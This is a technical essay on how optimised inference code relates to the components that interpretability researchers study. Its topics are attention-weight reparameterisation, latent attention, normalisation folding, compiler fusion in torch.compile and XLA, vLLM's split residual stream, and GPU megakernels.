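Write $z^h$ for head $h$'s weighted average of values, which has 128 numbers. Ordinary code stacks the 32 averages into one vector of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by one large output matrix. If we cut that matrix into blocks of 128 columns, one per head, we get

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^{32} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_O^h z^h$$

so the large multiplication already adds up the heads' separate contributions. Each number in the result is a sum of 4,096 small products, 128 from each head. A matrix-multiplication kernel works through them in slices and adds each slice to an accumulator on the chip. Suppose the first three heads contribute 3, −1 and 2 to some number in the result. With slices 128 wide, the accumulator holds 3, then 2, then 4. The second and third heads' contributions never appear by themselves, and the kernel writes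 only the final total to main memory. With slices 64 wide, the accumulator also stops halfway through each head.

Even interpretability software usually doesn't compute each attention head's contribution separately. TransformerLens, a library that attaches hooks to language models, has an option to do so, listed in *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*. The option is off by default because it can use a lot of memory, and it is off by default in the newer version too. For Llama-3.1-8B at 8,192 tokens and two bytes per number, the separate contributions would take 2.1 GB per layer, or 69 GB if all 32 layers were kept.

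Most experiments don't need each head's term computed separately. The term is $z^h$ times a fixed matrix, so overwriting $z^h$ with its value from another run has the same effect as overwriting the term.

In models with value biases, such as GPT-2, the division into heads is partly a convention. A value bias adds the same vector to every token's value. Since attention weights sum to one, this vector passes unchanged into the head's average, whatever the head attends to, and adds a constant to the layer's output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes an option that moves all these constants into the layer's output bias, because the layer's output is the same whichever head they belong to. However, the option can change the result of zero-ablation, since setting $z^h$ to zero removes the constant if the model has its original weights but not if the library has moved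 it. Ablation with the dataset average gives the same result either way, because the average includes the constant if it is still in the head.

### Different weights for the same head

Many pairs of matrices have the same QK product. Take any invertible 128 × 128 matrix $R$, replace $W_Q^h$ with $R W_Q^h$, and replace $W_K^h$ with $R^{-\top} W_K^h$, where $R^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose. Then

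$$(R W_Q^h)^\top (R^{-\top} W_K^h) = W_Q^{h\top} R^\top R^{-\top} W_K^h = W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h$$

The scores stay the same even though every query and key may have changed. Values can also change without affecting the head's output, if $R W_V^h$ replaces $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h R^{-1}$ replaces $W_O^h$. This is why the TransformerLens documentation calls queries, keys and values "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms".

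Llama's rotation, rotary position encoding (RoPE), removes most of the freedom in choosing $R$ for queries and keys. It groups the 128 dimensions into 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The scores then stay the same at every distance only if $R$ commutes with these rotations. Such an $R$ can only rotate each pair by a fixed angle and scale it by a fixed factor.

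For example, suppose one pair of dimensions holds (3, 0) in the query and (2, 5) in the key, after the position-dependent rotation. It contributes 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 6 to the score. If $R$ rotates the query's pair by 90 degrees and doubles it, the query becomes (0, 6). The key's pair rotates by the same angle but is halved, becoming (−2.5, 1). The contribution is still 6, so changing the query's first number from 3 to 0 has no effect on the model.

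Each pair has two free numbers, so a head has 128, compared with 128 × 128 = 16,384 without RoPE. Heads that share keys must also share $R$. The formulas in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) give a Llama layer 8 × 128 = 1,024 free numbers in its queries and keys, compared with 524,288 for a layer with 32 separate heads and no RoPE.

A claim that dimension 17 of a head's query encodes some property therefore applies to a particular set of weights, and may not hold for another set that computes exactly the same function. Without RoPE, $R$ can spread dimension 17 over all 128 dimensions. In Llama, a claim about the whole RoPE pair is safer, because the pair keeps its rotation speed and its contribution to each score. Value dimensions can be mixed with one another even in a model that uses RoPE. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this to rotate values so that they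 lose less precision when rounded to fewer bits.

Neurons are better defined than query dimensions because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In Llama, we can still multiply a neuron's vector $u_m$ by a constant and divide $d_m$ by it without changing the model's output. The constant can be negative, so the sign of a neuron's activation on some text means little without also looking at $d_m$.

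This freedom matters for methods that measure geometry inside a head. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding cached keys according to their cosine similarity. Stretching some dimensions of the keys and shrinking the same dimensions of the queries by the same factor changes these cosines but leaves the attention weights the same. They conclude that KeyDiff could keep different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but they do dispute that the cosines explain the computation.

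Rankings of heads can change too. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied the query matrices of trained models by constants, divided the key matrices by the same constants, and ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the two top-three lists shared a median of one head. In one sentiment classifier, pruning 22 heads by each ranking gave models that differed in 4 of the removed heads. One model's accuracy was 94.84% and the other's was 50.92%, about the same as guessing. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them gave the same decisions in both versions, because removal acts on a head's contribution rather than on its factors. These results are therefore a reason to distrust raw weight gradients, but not ablation.

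Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces only one set of weights, and that whatever is true of those weights is true of the model people use. But they point out that a researcher who wants to claim more has to show that the geometry recurs across training runs, which few do. The objection is also weaker for a converted or compressed model, because its weights may no longer be the ones that training produced.

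### Packed matrices and shared keys

Packing is the mildest of these changes because it preserves every query, key and value. GPT-2 has one matrix per layer that computes all three together, and its output for each token is three times as wide as the residual stream. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes how the library splits this output into three parts and gives each its own hook. A serving program can pack Llama's query, key and value matrices in the same way, so that one kernel replaces three and outputs 4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 = 6,144 numbers per token. A researcher only needs to know which columns to read.

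In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values as part of the model's design rather than as a later optimisation. The four heads in a Llama group still have different query and output matrices, so each has its own QK and OV products, attention pattern and term in the sum of head outputs.

TransformerLens has an option to ungroup the keys and values, which gives each head its own copy. The model computes the same function, but a researcher can patch one head's key without changing it for the other three heads that shared it. A Llama layer can therefore have 8 sets of keys or 32, depending on the program. Programs that split a model across GPUs sometimes copy keys and values too.

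### Latent attention in DeepSeek-V2

DeepSeek-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, goes further and stores no keys or values for its individual heads. Its successor DeepSeek-V3 has the same design, and *Anatomy of an LLM* (2025) goes through the equations. For each token $j$, the model compresses the normalised residual stream into a latent vector $c_j$ of 512 numbers. Each of its 128 heads has two matrices that expand this vector into a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

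$$c_j = W_{DKV}\, \hat{x}_j, \qquad k_j^h = W_{UK}^h\, c_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h\, c_j$$

All heads also share a separate 64-number key for position, to which the model applies RoPE. The cache therefore holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, while full keys and values for 128 heads would take 32,768.

A program can run this in two ways. In the plain form, it expands each latent vector into keys and values and then does ordinary attention. In the absorbed form, it moves the expansion matrices to the other side of the calculation:

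$$q_i^h \cdot \left(W_{UK}^h c_j\right) = \left(W_{UK}^{h\top} q_i^h\right) \cdot c_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, W_{UV}^h c_j = W_{UV}^h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, c_j$$

The program converts the query once into a vector of 512 numbers and compares it directly with the latent vectors. It then averages the latent vectors and applies $W_{UV}^h$ to the result. It can also multiply $W_{UK}^h$ into the query matrix and $W_{UV}^h$ into the output matrix in advance. Either way, the head's content keys and values never exist, even in a register. The position key has to be separate because otherwise a rotation that depends on position would come between the query matrix and $W_{UK}^h$, and no fixed matrix could replace the two.

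According to *TransMLA*, the purpose of absorption is to keep the cache from growing back to its original size. The dimensions determine how many multiplications each form needs. In the plain form, expanding one latent vector for one head takes 2 × 512 × 128 = 131,072 multiplications. Each pair of a query and an earlier token then takes 192 for the score and 128 for the average. The absorbed form takes 576 and 512 per pair, but the program converts only the new queries and outputs and never expands the old latent vectors.

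| Multiplications for one head | Plain form | Absorbed form |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a prompt of 8,192 tokens | 11.8 billion | 37.6 billion |
| Generating one token, with 8,192 in the cache | 1.08 billion | 9 million |

For the prompt, the plain form needs about a third as much arithmetic as the absorbed form, because the program expands each latent vector once and uses the result for many queries. When the program generates a reply, it has one new query at a time, and the absorbed form needs about 120 times less arithmetic than the plain form. A serving program therefore has good reason to use the plain form for the prompt and the absorbed form for the reply. If it does, the same head has keys and values while the program processes the prompt but not while it generates the reply. Engineers already write separate kernels for the two phases. For example, *ThunderMLA*, by Spector, Singhal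 and colleagues, presents a latent-attention kernel for generation only.

According to *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention module*, TransformerLens runs latent attention in its plain form, step by step, with hooks on the latent vectors and on the expanded queries, keys and values. It does not provide the usual query, key and value matrices for models that use latent attention.

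If a serving program uses the absorbed form, a researcher can still read a head's key for token $j$ by multiplying the cached $c_j$ by $W_{UK}^h$. Changing that key is harder, because overwriting $c_j$ would change the keys and values of all 128 heads. To change only one head's key by a vector $\delta$, the researcher would have to add $q_i^h \cdot \delta$, suitably scaled, to that head's score for token $j$ for every later query $q_i^h$. Absorption doesn't change the QK and OV products, so a claim about what the head attends to or copies means the same in both forms.

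### Folding normalisation into the next matrix

Before each attention and MLP layer, Llama divides the residual stream by its root mean square and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. If $\gamma$ is the vector of these weights, the next matrix computes

$$W \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\right) = \left(W\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\right) \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

so one can multiply $\gamma$ into the columns of $W$ in advance and drop it from the normalisation step. This is called folding. If a dimension has a normalisation weight of 3 and the next matrix multiplies it by 0.5, the folded matrix multiplies it by 1.5. Queries and keys come out the same, but the normalised vector between the two steps does not, since that dimension is now a third of what it was.

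Folding matters most for direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component contributes to the model's prediction by multiplying the component's output by the final matrix. This calculation leaves out the final normalisation weights unless they are folded into that matrix. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong attributions for this reason.

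TransformerLens used to fold weights by default when it loaded a model. Since version 3.0, announced in April (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*), it keeps the original weights unless the user asks for folding. Two researchers can therefore get different numbers for the same normalised vector in the same model if they load the model differently.

TransformerLens's old default also changed the residual stream in models such as GPT-2. Normalisation in these models subtracts the average over all dimensions, so nothing downstream depends on that average, and TransformerLens removed it from every matrix that writes to the stream.

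### Rotating the residual stream

Once the normalisation weights are folded in, one can rotate the whole residual stream. Let $Q$ be a 4,096 × 4,096 rotation. Multiply the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$ on the right. Each vector $x$ in the stream becomes $Qx$. Its root mean square does not change, because rotation preserves length, and the next layer reads

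$$(W Q^\top)(Q x) = W x$$

After the rotation, every query, key, value, attention weight and neuron activation is the same as before, apart from rounding. Elhage and colleagues describe this property as the residual stream having no privileged basis. $\gamma$ has to be folded into the weights before the rotation because it scales each dimension differently and so does not commute with a rotation.

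Some compression methods rotate a trained model's residual stream. SliceGPT rotates it so that some dimensions matter little, then deletes those dimensions. Only the deletion changes the model's output. QuaRot rotates the stream to spread out unusually large values, which would otherwise make it hard to store the numbers in four bits. Before rotation, these values are concentrated in a few dimensions, so the dimensions of a trained model are not all alike, even though the architecture would allow any rotation of them. A researcher could correctly report that dimension 300 of a model is always very large, while another could find nothing unusual about dimension 300 in a rotated copy that gives the same answers.

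Claims about directions are more robust to rotation, as long as the direction is rotated with the stream. If adding a vector $v$ makes the original model refuse requests, adding $Qv$ does the same in the rotated model, while adding $v$ will probably do something else. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends reporting quantities that no rotation can change, such as the lengths of vectors and the cosines between them. Cosines are safer than lengths because they also stay the same when the stream is rescaled. Doubling the embeddings and the output of everything that writes to the stream doubles every length, yet the next normalisation step cancels the change, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero.

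## How torch.compile, Triton and XLA regroup a layer's operations

Engineers wrote the FlashAttention kernels and worked out DeepSeek's absorbed matrices by hand. Compilers do similar rewriting automatically for whole models. With one call to torch.compile, a PyTorch user gets a program that computes the same function with different kernels, which may not start or end where an attention or MLP layer does.

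### From Python code to a graph

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, as the reference implementation does, and launches a kernel for each operation as soon as the Python code reaches it. Because PyTorch receives only one operation at a time, it cannot merge an operation with the next.

*PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how torch.compile gets around this. The first part of torch.compile, TorchDynamo, intercepts each Python function just before it runs and goes through the function's instructions one by one. When it reaches an instruction that works on tensors (PyTorch's arrays), such as an addition, it adds a node to a graph of operations.

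TorchDynamo's graph has less structure than the source code. In the source, the model is a list of 32 layers, and each layer's MLP is a named object with its own function. TorchDynamo copies the body of each function into the code that calls it and unrolls the loop over the layers. This produces one long sequence of operations such as multiplications and additions, with no single node that represents, for example, the MLP of layer 7.

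The graph also covers only one path through the code. If the code branches on the length of the text, TorchDynamo follows the branch that the current input takes and stores a guard, which checks whether a later input would take the same branch. *Trident* (2026) explains that on later calls, the program searches the versions it has already compiled and compiles another if none fits. By default, an input dimension of size 1 gets its own version. A model that processes a long prompt and then generates one token at a time may therefore run two compiled versions of the same layer, with different kernels.

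Some Python code, such as a branch that depends on the value of a tensor, cannot go into the graph. When TorchDynamo reaches such code, it makes a graph break. It compiles the graph it has so far, lets Python run the unsupported code, and starts a new graph afterward. Any value that the program needs after the break has to exist as a tensor, so no fused kernel can extend across a break. Ansel and colleagues found no breaks in 41 of 46 language models from the HuggingFace library, and the graphs had about 613 operations on average.

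Mixture-of-experts models have more breaks because the data determine which parts of the model run. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 breaks in OLMoE, a small model of this type. Removing all of them made the model three times slower, so an engineer may have good reason to leave them in.

### From the graph to Triton kernels

The next step breaks complicated operations into simpler ones. According to PyTorch's overview, this reduces more than 2,000 operators to about 250. For example, Ansel and colleagues describe replacing a base-2 logarithm with a natural logarithm followed by a multiplication by 1.4427. SiLU can similarly become a sigmoid and a multiplication.

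TorchInductor, the default compiler backend, then represents each array as a function that computes one of its elements. For the base-2 logarithm, the function loads element $i$ of the input, takes its natural logarithm, multiplies that by the constant $1/\ln 2$ and returns the product. The natural logarithm is a step inside this function and has no array of its own.

A scheduler decides which operations share a kernel. It lists all pairs that it could merge, ranks them, merges the best pair that is still legal, and continues until no pairs are left. The ranking depends on the kind of operations, how many bytes of memory traffic the merger would save, and how close together the operations were in the original graph. The main restriction is the order in which the data become available. For example, if one operation writes an array from front to back and the next reads it from back to front,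 they cannot share a kernel. Neither the ranking nor this restriction depends on whether two operations belong to the same attention head or layer.

Finally, TorchInductor writes the kernels in Triton, a Python-like programming language from OpenAI whose programs work on a block of numbers at a time. As Ringlein and colleagues explain, the programmer specifies which block to load, what to compute and where to store the result, and Triton's compiler manages the on-chip memory and coordinates the threads. In TorchInductor's Triton code for the base-2 logarithm, one line loads a block, the next lines compute the logarithm and multiply it, and the last line stores the product. The intermediate results have names such as tmp1.

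For matrix multiplications, TorchInductor usually either calls a library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS or fills in a template that a programmer has already optimised. *PyGraph* (2025) notes that a compiled model can therefore contain both Triton and library kernels.

### XLA's fusion passes

XLA is the compiler behind Google's JAX and TensorFlow. Ansel and colleagues point out that JAX was built on XLA from the start and that its users must write code XLA can handle. For example, functions must not have side effects, and Python branches cannot depend on the data. JAX can therefore capture the graph more simply than TorchDynamo.

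XLA represents the model as a graph of instructions called HLO and rewrites it in a series of passes. A fusion pass replaces several instructions with a single fusion instruction, which contains a small graph and usually becomes one kernel. On GPUs, one pass merges an instruction into those that use its result, such as a SiLU into the multiplication after it, starting with the merges it estimates will save the most time. Another pass builds kernels that write several results, which is useful when one operation uses a sum and another uses a normalised copy of it. A third combines small, independent operations into one kernel to reduce the number of kernel launches. Like TorchInductor, XLA leaves most large matrix multiplications to libraries or special Triton kernels.

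Different compilers can group the operations in the same graph differently. Ansel and colleagues gave identical graphs to several compilers and ran the results on an A100 GPU. For the HuggingFace models in half precision, TorchInductor's code was on average 1.91 times as fast as eager PyTorch, and XLA's was 1.16 times as fast. The compilers had clearly produced different kernels for the same model, though these tests are from 2023 and are a poor guide to which compiler is faster today.

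### What the compiler preserves

These compilers are designed to preserve the outputs for given inputs, within a numerical tolerance, but not the intermediate values, their order or their names.

If a function changes a Python list that other code can access, the version compiled with TorchDynamo makes the same change, though it may combine several steps into one at the end. If the function creates a list, changes it and discards it, the compiled version can omit all of those steps, because this doesn't affect any code outside the function. Similarly, the compiled program must produce any tensor that the function returns or stores for later, such as a new entry in the KV cache, but the compiler can choose whether to produce the other intermediate tensors.

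Even for the outputs, the equivalence is exact only in real-number arithmetic, since regrouping can change the rounding, and compilers occasionally have bugs.

### The gated MLP of Llama-3.1-8B

This example covers the running example's MLP layer, from just after its input normalisation to the normalised vector that the next layer's attention reads. Written out in source code, this span has twelve operations, excluding conversions between number formats. The table shows how they are typically grouped after compilation, with library kernels for the matrix multiplications.

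| Operation in the source | Numbers per token | Kernel after compilation | Reaches main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate multiplication, $g_m \cdot \hat{x}'$ | 14,336 | 1 | yes |
| Up multiplication, $u_m \cdot \hat{x}'$ | 14,336 | 2 | yes |
| SiLU of the gate values | 14,336 | 3 | no |
| Product with the up values | 14,336 | 3 | yes |
| Down multiplication, $\sum_m a_m d_m$ | 4,096 | 4 | yes |
| Addition to the residual stream | 4,096 | 5 | yes |
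| Square | 4,096 | 5 | no |
| Mean of the squares | 1 | 5 | no |
| Addition of a tiny constant | 1 | 5 | no |
| Inverse square root | 1 | 5 | no |
| Scaling by the inverse square root | 4,096 | 5 | no |
| Multiplication by the weights $\gamma$ | 4,096 | 5 | yes |

Eager mode writes all twelve results to main memory, a total of 77,827 numbers per token. The compiled code writes only six of them, a total of 55,296 numbers. The neuron activations are among the six because the down multiplication is a separate kernel and has to read them from main memory.

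Kernel 5 contains the end of one component and the start of the next. It adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, which is this layer's last operation, and then normalises the sum for the next layer's attention heads. Most of the kernel's operations belong to the next layer.

The compiler can fuse more operations if it uses a template for the matrix multiplications, because simple element-by-element operations can then join their kernels. The kernel for the up multiplication can read the gate values, apply SiLU and write only the product. The kernel for the down multiplication can add the residual stream before writing its output. Then only the gate values, the neuron activations, the new residual stream and its normalised form reach main memory, a total of 36,864 numbers per token.

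The program then never stores the MLP's output in its own array. A researcher can estimate it by subtracting the residual stream before the MLP from the stream after it, but rounding limits the accuracy. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If one dimension of the stream is 100 and the MLP adds 0.3, the program stores 100.5, and the subtraction gives 0.5. Multiplying the stored neuron activations by the down matrix again is more accurate.

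How much code the user compiles at once also affects which operations can share a kernel. *TorchTitan* (2024) presents a PyTorch program for training language models that compiles each transformer layer separately, partly to save time, because identical layers need compiling only once. The addition at the end of one layer and the normalisation at the start of the next are then in different compiled functions, so they cannot share a kernel.

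Kernels that merge several operations are common. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) examined a recommendation model being trained on Meta's own chips and found that TorchInductor's kernels merged 3.9 operations on average and 12 at most. Fusion can speed up an operation without speeding up the whole model. On an A100, Sakthivel and colleagues' fused normalisation kernel took 0.031 milliseconds at a width of 4,096, compared with 0.279 milliseconds for the unfused version. But in OLMoE, fused kernels for normalisation and routing together made no difference to the total time in the main comparison, because most of that time went on waiting for kernel launches.

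### The residual stream as two tensors

The usual code for a transformer layer, such as the example in PyTorch's documentation, returns the residual stream as one tensor, with the attention and MLP outputs already added to it.

The Llama layer in vLLM's source code returns two tensors, hidden_states (the MLP's output) and residual (the residual stream from before the MLP). The next layer's first normalisation step adds them and normalises the sum. On NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM has a fused kernel that does both, overwriting hidden_states with the normalised vector and residual with the sum.

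Suppose one dimension of the residual stream is 5 when it enters a layer, the attention heads add 2 and the MLP adds −3. The reference implementation returns 4, while vLLM returns −3 and 7. If the next layer's attention heads add 1, vLLM then continues as follows.

| Point in the run | hidden_states | residual |
|---|---|---|
| End of the layer | −3 (MLP output) | 7 (stream before the MLP) |
| After the next layer's first normalisation | 4, normalised | 4 (stream) |
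| After its attention heads | 1 (attention output) | 4 (stream before attention) |
| After its second normalisation | 5, normalised | 5 (stream) |

So no single tensor holds the residual stream at the boundary between the layers. The value 4 first exists inside a kernel that belongs to the next layer, and it is then in main memory while the attention heads run. A researcher can get the stream at the boundary by adding the two tensors, and can set it to some value $p$ by writing $p$ into `residual` and zeros into `hidden_states`. Overwriting only `hidden_states` with $p$ would give a stream of $p + 7$.

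vLLM also has a plain PyTorch version of this step, in which the two results differ in precision. It adds the tensors in 32-bit arithmetic and normalises that sum, but it rounds the sum to the model's usual format before storing it as the new residual. With the earlier numbers, the attention heads would read a normalised 100.3, while the stored stream would be 100.5.

An array's name does not always show what it holds. For models that run on several GPUs, vLLM has a fused kernel that also adds up the GPUs' partial results and writes the new residual stream into an array called hidden_states. According to the documentation, vLLM's torch.compile passes would normally do this fusion, and the separate function is for models that run in eager mode.

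Other libraries also merge the residual addition with RMSNorm. Modular's `RMSNormResidualAdd` returns the normalised vector and the sum from a single kernel launch. The documentation for open-lm-engine's `xma.functional.fused_residual_add_rmsnorm` calls the sum the "updated residual stream", so at least some kernel programmers use the same term for this quantity as interpretability researchers do.

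Ringlein and colleagues explain that vLLM leaves attention to separate backends and uses torch.compile for simpler parts such as normalisation and projection layers. This grouping follows from that division, because the code between two attention calls runs from one layer's attention output matrix, through its MLP, to the next layer's queries, keys and values.

### Eliminated, duplicated and recomputed operations

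Merging operations is only part of what these compilers do. They also remove operations and perform others more than once.

When TorchInductor generates a kernel, it reuses the results of repeated expressions. Suppose the source code computes the sigmoid of the gate values twice, for different purposes. If both computations end up in the same kernel, the kernel computes the sigmoid once and uses the result in both places. A researcher could change the two values separately in the reference implementation, but not in the compiled kernel, because both uses share one value.

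The compiler can also remove copying operations. If the source computes two arrays and then joins them end to end, the compiler can allocate the joined array first and have each kernel write its result directly into its part of that array. The joining step then needs no kernel, and the two arrays never exist separately.

Duplication does the opposite and turns one value into several. Suppose two kernels both need the SiLU of the gate values. Storing it takes four passes over the array: one to read the gate values, one to write the SiLU, and one for each kernel to read it. If each kernel reads the gate values and applies SiLU itself, two passes are enough. The program then computes the SiLU twice and never writes it to memory. A researcher patching it would have to change both copies, because changing only one would produce a state that no change to the single value in the source could. TorchInductor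 limits how many operations it merges in this way before it writes the result to memory.

A kernel can compute the same value twice. If a token's vector is short enough, the normalisation kernel keeps all of it on the chip. Otherwise, the kernel goes through the vector in blocks, once to find the mean square and again to scale the values. On the second pass, it may add the MLP's output to the residual stream again rather than read a stored sum.

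Recomputation happens on a larger scale in training. The backward pass needs many values from the forward pass, and the compiler has to choose which to store. Ansel and colleagues describe how it treats this as a minimum-cut problem, looking for the smallest set of stored values from which the program can recompute the rest. For the gated MLP, storing the gate values, up values, SiLU outputs and neuron activations would take 57,344 numbers per token. Storing only the gate and up values takes 28,672, and the backward pass can quickly recompute the other two from them. Each neuron's activation is then computed twice during a training step, once in each pass, and need not stay in memory in between.

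### FlashAttention kernels without hand-written code

Standard TorchInductor can match the usual attention formula and substitute a hand-written FlashAttention kernel, but it does not derive FlashAttention from the formula. If a researcher changes the formula, it may fall back on separate kernels and store the attention scores. *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which a Llama model with modified attention ran out of memory under ordinary torch.compile for this reason.

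Flashlight is an extension of TorchInductor that generates FlashAttention-style kernels from ordinary PyTorch code. Matrix multiplications normally bypass TorchInductor's scheduler, so Flashlight rewrites them as loops that multiply and add, which the scheduler can merge with other loops. It also allows a parallelizable loop to run in sequence, so that a kernel can use a query's scores as it produces them instead of storing them all first.

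Another obstacle is the softmax. Flashlight uses the rule $e^{a-b} = e^a / e^b$ to convert it automatically into FlashAttention's version, which keeps a running maximum. You et al. prove that this transformation is valid for any operations that satisfy certain algebraic rules, so the compiler does not need a special case for softmax.

The remaining step is the multiplication by the values. Its loops don't match those of the score calculation, because it has its own loop over the output vector's dimension. But a head's output vector has only 64 or 128 numbers, which fit into one tile. The loop over tiles in that dimension therefore has a single step and can be removed, and the remaining loops match.

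The result is one Triton kernel. In the example from You et al., the source code has a variable for the attention weights, but the compiled program never materialises them. The user only has to add an option to the torch.compile call, so one argument far from the attention layer's code can determine whether the attention weights reach main memory.

FlashInfer's hand-written kernels were faster than Flashlight's on almost all the standard forms of attention in the Flashlight paper's tests on A100 and H100 GPUs. Flashlight did best on unusual forms. For the gated attention in AlphaFold2, a model that predicts protein structures, Flashlight's kernels were at least five times as fast as those from ordinary torch.compile, although the whole model sped up by only 6% to 9%. Flashlight is a modified copy of PyTorch rather than part of the standard release, and the tests covered only inference. *Insum*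 (2025) also builds matrix multiplication into TorchInductor's loop descriptions, but does so to generate fused kernels for sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros.

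## A whole model run as one GPU program

Even a well-compiled model runs as a long series of kernels, and each kernel normally has to finish before the next can start. In May 2025, Stanford's Hazy Research group published a program that runs all of Llama-3.2-1B as a single kernel, called a megakernel. The model is a smaller relative of the running example and has the same kinds of components, in 16 layers.

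Spector, Juravsky and colleagues wanted to close the gaps between kernels, as they explain in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*. An H100 needs about 740 microseconds to read the model's 2.48 GB of weights, so it could generate at most about 1,350 tokens per second for one user. An ordinary program launches about seven kernels per layer, or 112 per token. At each boundary, most processors wait for the slowest one to finish, and then the next kernel has to load its first weights. If each boundary takes five microseconds, the gaps add 560 microseconds per token, and the speed falls to about 770 tokens per second. The group found that vLLM and SGLang used at most half of the GPU's memory bandwidth on this task.

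### Seven instructions in place of a hundred kernels

The megakernel starts an interpreter on every processor of the GPU. Each interpreter executes its own list of instructions, which a Python program writes in advance and the GPU can reuse for hundreds of tokens. There are seven types of instruction. Each instruction does a small part of an operation, such as computing a few entries of a matrix-vector product, so many processors usually share one operation.

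| Instruction type | Result | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, query, key and value matrices, position rotation | Queries, keys and values | Start of the attention layer |
| Attention | Weighted averages of values | Middle of each head |
| Attention reduction, for long texts | Merged averages | None, because it only joins partial results |
| Output matrix and residual addition | Residual stream after attention | End of all heads |
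| Normalisation, gate and up matrices, SiLU | Neuron activations | First half of the MLP layer |
| Down matrix and residual addition | Residual stream after the MLP | Second half of the MLP layer |
| Normalisation and final matrix | A score for each possible next token | Output of the model |

No instruction type corresponds to a whole attention head or MLP layer, but the residual stream itself passes from one instruction to the next. Two types end by adding to the stream, and three begin by normalising it. vLLM's ordinary code postpones the addition and passes on two tensors instead. The megakernel's handling of the stream is therefore closer to the interpretability description, although the megakernel merges far more operations.

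Each instruction that computes queries, keys or values first normalises the whole residual stream separately, because sharing one result would require another round of waiting. *We Bought the Whole GPU*, a later post by Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, reports that the program performs the same normalisation over a hundred times at this step. The single normalised vector $\hat{x}_i$ in the equations therefore corresponds to more than a hundred short-lived copies on the chip, and a researcher who wanted to patch it would have to change them all.

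### Counters instead of kernel boundaries

An ordinary kernel starts after the previous kernels have finished, so its inputs are complete. An instruction inside a megakernel has no such guarantee, so the program keeps an array of counters in main GPU memory, all starting at zero. Each instruction adds one to a counter when it finishes, and any instruction that needs its result waits until that counter reaches a set target.

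Counters let the program divide work more finely than separate kernels do. The MLP layer of Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 neurons, and the program handles their activations in four chunks, each with its own counter. Suppose 32 instructions each compute 64 of the 2,048 neurons in a chunk. Once that chunk's counter reaches 32, the down multiplication can start on it, even if the other three chunks are unfinished. The program can add up the MLP's output one chunk at a time because that output is a sum over neurons.

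The same instructions also do the residual addition, so the stored residual stream probably goes through states in which only some of the neurons have contributed. If one dimension is 5 before the MLP and the chunks add 2, −3, 4 and 1, it would go from 5 to 7, 4, 8 and 9, while in the reference implementation it would go directly from 5 to 9. The intermediate values would be different if the chunks finished in another order.

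A counter records how many instructions have finished but not which ones. *AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) presents a system that generates megakernels and checks their schedules before running them. It rejects any schedule in which an instruction waits for only some of the instructions that share a counter. If the target in the example were 31, the down multiplication could start while any one of the 32 groups of neurons was missing. The system also rejects a list that puts an instruction before one whose result it needs, because the processor would wait forever for work further down its own list.

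Running the model as one program removes the kernel boundaries but keeps the data dependencies of the computational graph, and a compiler can derive the schedule from them. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns PyTorch models into megakernels by cutting each operation into tasks that each run on one of the GPU's processors. A task has to wait for another if it reads any part of an array that the other writes. For Qwen3-8B, the compiler turns 293 operations into 13,867 tasks.

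### Which layer is running

Weights do not depend on the input, so a processor can load the weights for its next instruction while it finishes the current one. To make room, the Llama-1B program divides most of each processor's shared memory into 13 pages of 16 KiB. An instruction releases each page after its last use, and the next instruction can start filling that page immediately. The processor may briefly hold weights from two layers.

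Different processors on the GPU may then be working on different layers at the same time. One may be computing the last neuron activations of layer 7 while another applies the down matrix to an earlier chunk. A third may have finished its share and be loading the query weights of layer 8. For a single token, though, the third processor can only load weights ahead of time. It has to normalise the whole residual stream before it can compute a query, and the stream is incomplete until every processor has finished layer 7.

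With many tokens, the arithmetic of different layers can overlap too. The later post by Spector and colleagues describes a megakernel that runs Llama-70B on eight GPUs. Some processors apply the down matrix to the later tokens in a batch while others normalise the earlier tokens for the next layer. The post's timing charts show neighbouring processors running different operations. Processors in this version take instructions from a shared queue as they become free, so which processor works on a given head can vary from one run to the next.

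Heads in the same layer can also be at different stages. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a program for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. As soon as the attention output for one group of heads is ready, the program multiplies it by that group's part of the output matrix, even if another group's queries haven't been computed yet. The program computes each group's contribution to the residual stream separately, while ordinary code computes only the sum over all heads.

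In this model, the attention heads and the MLP experts of a layer read the same normalised vector, and neither depends on the other's output, so engineers can choose which runs first. Cohere tried three orders with one request at a time. All three gave correct outputs, at speeds of 291, 282 and 236 tokens per second. Timing on the GPU is therefore poor evidence that one component acts before another in the model, unless the second also depends on the first's output.

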